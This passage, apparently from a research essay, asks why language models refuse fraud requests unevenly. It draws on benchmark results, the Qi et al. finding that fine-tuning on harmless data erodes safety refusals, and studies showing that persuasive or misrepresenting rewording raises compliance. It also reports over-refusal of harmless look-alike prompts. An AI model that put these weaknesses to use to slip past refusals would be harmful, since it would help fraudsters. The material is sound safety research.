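The test set would have to be larger than the usual ones. The number of prompts needed to detect a change in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

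n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, if each model answers a separate set of prompts. A fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 prompts per model. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce the number, but SORRY-Bench has only ten for each topic, so on its fraud topic the same fall would be a single answer. And because refusals may spread to the bank message but not to the café reviews, each kind of fraud would need a test set of its own.

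## Does dataset coverage explain uneven refusal of fraud requests?

Thin coverage could explain why a model refuses the bank message but writes the café reviews, though nobody appears to have tested this directly. The most suggestive evidence is from 2023, when researchers trained two chat models on harmless data and both models' refusals fell more for fraud than for most other subjects. Several other causes could produce the same pattern.

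### How uneven the refusals are

Xie and colleagues measured refusals by topic for 56 models, most of which developers have since replaced. Each model answered SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether the answer gave substantial help. On average, models helped with 9–11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. They helped with 74–80% of requests for legal advice or for texts promoting a religion or an ethical belief. Fraud is in neither group, so its average lies between 11% and 74%.

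Refusal rates varied more between models than between topics. Claude 2.1 refused almost every request in the 24 topics on hate speech and crime, which include fraud and financial crime. Eight models, several of them from the French company Mistral, helped with more than half of all 440 requests and were similarly willing to help with fraud.

A model's score for one topic is imprecise because it depends on only ten prompts. If a model would help with 30% of all possible fraud requests, its score on a random ten has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 points, so a score of 10% or 50% would not be unusual. Xie and colleagues found that repeated runs gave very similar overall results, but repeating the test can't correct for unrepresentative prompts. Averaging over 56 models doesn't correct for them either, since all the models answered the same ten prompts.

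The topics are also too broad for comparing the bank message, the IT call and the café reviews. SORRY-Bench has no topic for pretexting or fake reviews, and its sample fraud request is for a letter from a lottery committee asking a supposed winner to pay a fee.

Newer models also refuse unevenly. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 models, including small versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The gap between a model's best and worst category within a test averaged 16.8 points in tests of how models handle harmful material, and 41.1 points in tests of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful.

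Some of the smaller gap is probably chance, but the gap of 41 points is much too large for chance alone. One of the tests has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 39 in each. With so few prompts per category, a model with a true score of 95% in every category would still show a gap of about 12 points between its best and worst categories.

Models that seem equally safe can also differ in how often they answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 97.5 and 98.2 on the harmful-material tests, but GPT-4o answered 93% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, while gpt-oss-120b answered only 15%. Deception is one of OR-Bench's ten categories, so a bank that wants a sample scam message for staff training might get it from one model but not the other.

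Deniz and colleagues interpret the gaps as a kind of overfitting, in which safety training raises refusals for the harms it includes but generalises poorly to others. This is close to the coverage explanation, but they tested finished models without comparing the gaps with any training data, and their averages do not separate fraud from other harms.

### Fraud refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found a sign that safety training may protect less well against fraud than against other harms. They started with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, which both refused nearly all harmful requests. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, and also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. None of this data was meant to teach anything harmful.

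The test was HEx-PHI, which the researchers built for this study from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
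| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The "before" figures for the same model differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.)

Some categories weakened more than others. In all five cases, the more vulnerable ones included malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning.

Qi and colleagues suggested that refusal may be uneven because the developers' safety data or the pretraining text covered some categories more than others. They did not decide between the two, but expected that strengthening the weak categories would make models safer overall after training on harmless data.

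They did not test that with extra fraud examples. In the closest experiment, they mixed general safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset into Alpaca. With 250 of these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. These rates combine all 11 categories, so they don't show whether the fraud refusals recovered.

The pattern recurred across two models and three datasets, so it probably didn't come from a quirk of one training run. The prompts could still explain it, because every test used the same 30 fraud requests. If these happened to be milder than the 30 about child abuse, for example, the models would seem worse at refusing fraud in every test.

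Requests in all four weak categories can often pass for ordinary office work, such as writing code, planning a business or drafting a persuasive email. Alpaca and Dolly train a model to do that sort of work, so training on these harmless datasets may weaken refusals of fraud more than refusals of hate speech, even if the safety data covered both equally well.

Harmless training can also reduce refusals more for fraud than for hate speech even if it weakens the model's tendency to refuse both equally. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m measures how strongly the model favors refusing over answering. If m starts at 6 for hate speech and 3 for fraud, the model refuses 99.8% of hate speech requests and 95% of fraud requests, a difference that a test with 30 prompts per category could easily miss. If harmless training then lowers m by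 3 for both, the model refuses 95% of hate speech requests and 50% of fraud requests.

The result may mean only that fraud refusals were weaker than other refusals from the start. Sparse coverage of fraud in the datasets could cause that, but so could conflicting labels or requests that look harmless.

### What later studies tested

Testing the first suggestion would require varying the original safety data by category, which none of the later studies below did. They mostly changed the harmless data or looked for the mechanism behind the loss of refusals.

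Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that training on harmless examples disrupts a general pathway from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The models they tested initially gave almost no unsafe answers on HEx-PHI. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The models still had an internal signal for refusing, but the signal for complying had become stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase could also halve the rate of unsafe answers, without further training.

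A shared pathway should affect every category, so it doesn't explain by itself why fraud refusals would be affected more, but it could if some categories also start with smaller refusal margins than others. Guo and colleagues measured a margin of this kind, the difference between the model's highest scores for refusing and for complying words at the start of its answer, but averaged it over all the harmful prompts. Calculating it separately for fraud, before any harmless training, would be a fairly easy way to find out whether fraud refusals start out weaker.

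Over-refusal may also contribute. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. Fraud refusals might be especially affected if models tend to over-refuse ordinary requests about money or persuasion. But the researchers report their main results for whole benchmarks and did not vary the models' original safety data, so they tested neither of the explanations from 2023.

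In the same study, training on ordinary harmless data did little damage. Afterward, the average harmfulness of three models' answers to SORRY-Bench was between 1.08 and 1.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. This effect was far milder than the collapse that Guo and colleagues observed. Part of the difference may be that Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA limits the early damage.

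*DataShield* (2026) breaks harmful answers down by topic on HEx-PHI and two other benchmarks. It compares an original model with versions trained on 1,000 high-risk or 1,000 low-risk harmless examples. Harmful answers appeared in several categories. Because the safety data was the same throughout, the comparison can't show whether that data caused the differences between topics.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes that are closer to the pretraining explanation. One is "elasticity", a tendency for fine-tuned models to slip back towards their pretrained behaviour because the pretraining data is so much larger. Another is how similar the safety data is to the later training data.

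The content of the harmless data matters. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model itself had written. Training on its own answers weakened refusals far less. The loss of refusals therefore seems to come mainly from learning new content or a new style, and much less from the training process itself. This doesn't explain why refusals of fraud requests would be more vulnerable, but any explanation has to include the later training data.

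### What each explanation predicts about the café reviews

If a model refuses to write the bank message but writes the café reviews, each explanation predicts different responses to further tests.

| Explanation | What a tester should find | What should make the model refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | The model writes fake reviews of hotels and apps too | Training on varied refusals of fake reviews |
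| Conflicting labels | The model refuses on some attempts and not on others | Relabelling the existing examples |
| Developer's rules | The developer's other models do the same, and its published rules allow it | A change in the rules |
| Ambiguous request | The model refuses if the user says the customers are invented | A clearer statement of the purpose |
| Pretraining | Models built on the same base share the weakness, whatever their safety data | A different base model |
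| Chance | The pattern disappears with new prompts or a second training run | Possibly nothing more than retraining |

Differences between companies' rules explain much of the uneven refusal outside fraud. GPT-4o helped with 30% of SORRY-Bench requests, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) helped with only 11%, although OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the rise to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which allow more discussion of sex, politics and regulated subjects such as law. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for medical, financial or legal advice, in line with Google's policy on inaccuracies that could cause harm.

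Developers' rules are a poor explanation for uneven refusal of obvious fraud, though. HEx-PHI's categories come from the two developers' own lists of prohibited uses, yet refusals of fraud requests still weakened more than refusals in most other categories. Rules more plausibly explain uneven refusal of requests for fake reviews, because a developer may ban fraud without making clear whether an invented café review counts, leaving the people who write its safety data to decide.

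Wording also appears to affect refusals. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 requests in 20 ways and tested several models on the new versions. Adding technical terms raised every model's rate of help by 8–19 points. Persuasion had a larger effect, and a technique called misrepresentation raised GPT-4o's rate from 30% to 95%. The topics stayed the same, so a model's refusals can depend on how a user presents a request at least as much as on its subject.

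Ambiguity, rather than thin coverage, could plausibly explain why the model writes the café reviews. If the user asks only for "ten reviews of my café", the model can't tell whether they are fakes or sample text for a website design. Saying that the customers don't exist, and that the reviews will appear under their names, removes the doubt. If the model refuses this clearer request, ambiguity was probably part of why it complied with the original.

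But this test doesn't fully separate thin coverage from ambiguity. A model with no training on fake reviews might still refuse the explicit version because the open lie resembles other harms it has learned to refuse. If a model writes the reviews even after the user admits the deception, ambiguity can't explain the result, but thin coverage, permissive rules or labels that favour writing them could.

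Conflicting labels are hard to detect from a model's behavior alone, because partial transfer from other kinds of fraud could also make its refusals unstable. Someone would have to search the training data to check whether the relevant examples have conflicting labels or are missing.

A single comparison between two trained models is weak evidence about any one kind of fraud, because results vary by chance between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which controls such things as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model helped with ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 of the 440 prompts. The share for a topic with only ten prompts could vary more.

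### How well coverage fits the evidence

Fraud isn't among the three subjects that models refuse most reliably, even though it was one of the most common topics in the ten older test sets that Xie and colleagues surveyed. The top three all concern harassment, sexual crimes or crimes involving children, so severity seems to predict those refusals better than the number of public prompts does. The comparison is rough, because developers' training data may not have the same mix of topics as the test sets, and developers may train especially hard on the worst crimes.

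A second difficulty is that refusals learned from other harms can carry over to fraud, so a model trained on few fraud examples might still refuse most fraud requests, at least when they are obviously harmful.

The third difficulty is that OpenAI and Meta did not publish the full safety data behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat. Qi and colleagues could therefore only infer from the models' behaviour that the data might be uneven, and using that inference to explain the same behaviour would be circular. Counts from BeaverTails or WildGuardMix don't show whether the private data is uneven, because nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles these public datasets.

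However, all three objections are about fraud as a broad category. If a developer had thousands of phishing examples and no fake reviews, fraud would be common in the data and transfer would help the model refuse obvious scams, but the model could still write the café reviews.

Missing subtypes could also make a single model look inconsistent across benchmarks, since two tests might use the label "fraud" for different mixes of requests. If a model refuses 95% of phishing requests and 20% of requests for mild deception, its expected refusal rate would be 72.5% (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20) on a test with seven phishing prompts and three mild ones. With three phishing prompts and seven mild ones, the rate would be 42.5%.

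This version of the coverage explanation is the most plausible, but also the easiest to defend against contrary evidence. If a model trained on many fake-review examples still wrote the café reviews, someone could say that it lacked examples about cafés. The explanation is testable only if researchers list the subtypes before they see any results.

Olmo 3 allows a relatively easy first check because all its training data is public. Researchers could count the refusals in that data for phishing, pretexting and fake reviews, then test the finished model on new requests of each kind. If the model least often refused the kind with the fewest training refusals, coverage would be a more credible explanation. This would still be only a correlation, because fake reviews are also milder and more ambiguous than phishing, which could itself lead to fewer refusals.

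### An experiment to separate the explanations

A stronger test would train several copies of a base model that has had no safety training, varying only the share of safety examples that involve fraud. Each copy would get the same ordinary instructions, the same harmless look-alikes and exactly 2,000 safety examples. Copies with more fraud examples would get fewer examples about other harms.

| Version | Fraud among the 2,000 safety examples |
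|---|---|
| No fraud | 0 |
| Small, phishing only | 100 about phishing |
| Small, mixed | 25 each about phishing, investment scams, pretexting and fake reviews |
| Large, phishing only | 400 about phishing |
| Large, mixed | 100 each about the same four subtypes |
| Large, mixed, conflicting | The same 400 requests, but 40% have answers that help |

The "no fraud" version would also have to leave out fraud filed under other labels.

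Each version would need several random seeds. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, five runs spanned 9 points. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation there was roughly 4 points. A comparison between two single runs would then have a margin of error of about 11 points (1.96 × 4 × √2). With five runs of each version, the margin would fall to about 5 points. Six versions with five seeds each would take 30 training runs, which is affordable with a small model.

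The tests should cover each subtype separately, with several hundred new requests and a harmless partner for each one. The partner of the café request might ask for ten sample reviews, clearly marked as samples, for a website design. A useful measure is

D = R(harmful) − R(harmless)

where R is the share of requests that the model refuses. Suppose extra training examples raise refusals of fake reviews from 40% to 70%, but also raise refusals of the harmless partners from 5% to 35%. D is 35 points both times. The model has become more cautious about reviews without getting any better at recognising fake ones.

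If the number of fraud examples matters most, both large versions with consistent answers should refuse more reliably than the small ones on every subtype. If missing subtypes are the problem, the phishing-only versions should refuse the bank message but still write the café reviews, even with 400 examples, while the mixed versions should refuse both. If transfer is strong enough, the version with no fraud examples will do nearly as well as the rest, and coverage will matter little. The version with conflicting answers keeps the requests the same, so it shows how much inconsistency weakens refusal.

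To test whether ambiguity explains the uneven refusals, half the requests for fake reviews could state that the customers are invented, and half could leave this unclear. If every version of the model refuses the explicit requests and answers the unclear ones, more training examples are unlikely to be the main remedy.

A second stage would test the 2023 result. Researchers would fine-tune each finished model on Dolly and measure its refusals again, for fraud and for several other harms. They would also include a model trained on equal numbers of safety examples for every harm, and match the test requests for severity. If fraud refusals still weakened most in that model, at least part of the cause would have to lie in pretraining, the harmless data or the requests themselves, rather than in uneven safety data. Repeating the experiment with a different base model would help isolate the effect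 of pretraining.

The design holds the rules constant, so it can't measure how much they matter. To measure that, researchers would need to write two sets of answers to the same requests and train a model on each. For example, one set could treat fake reviews as fraud and the other could treat them as ordinary marketing copy.
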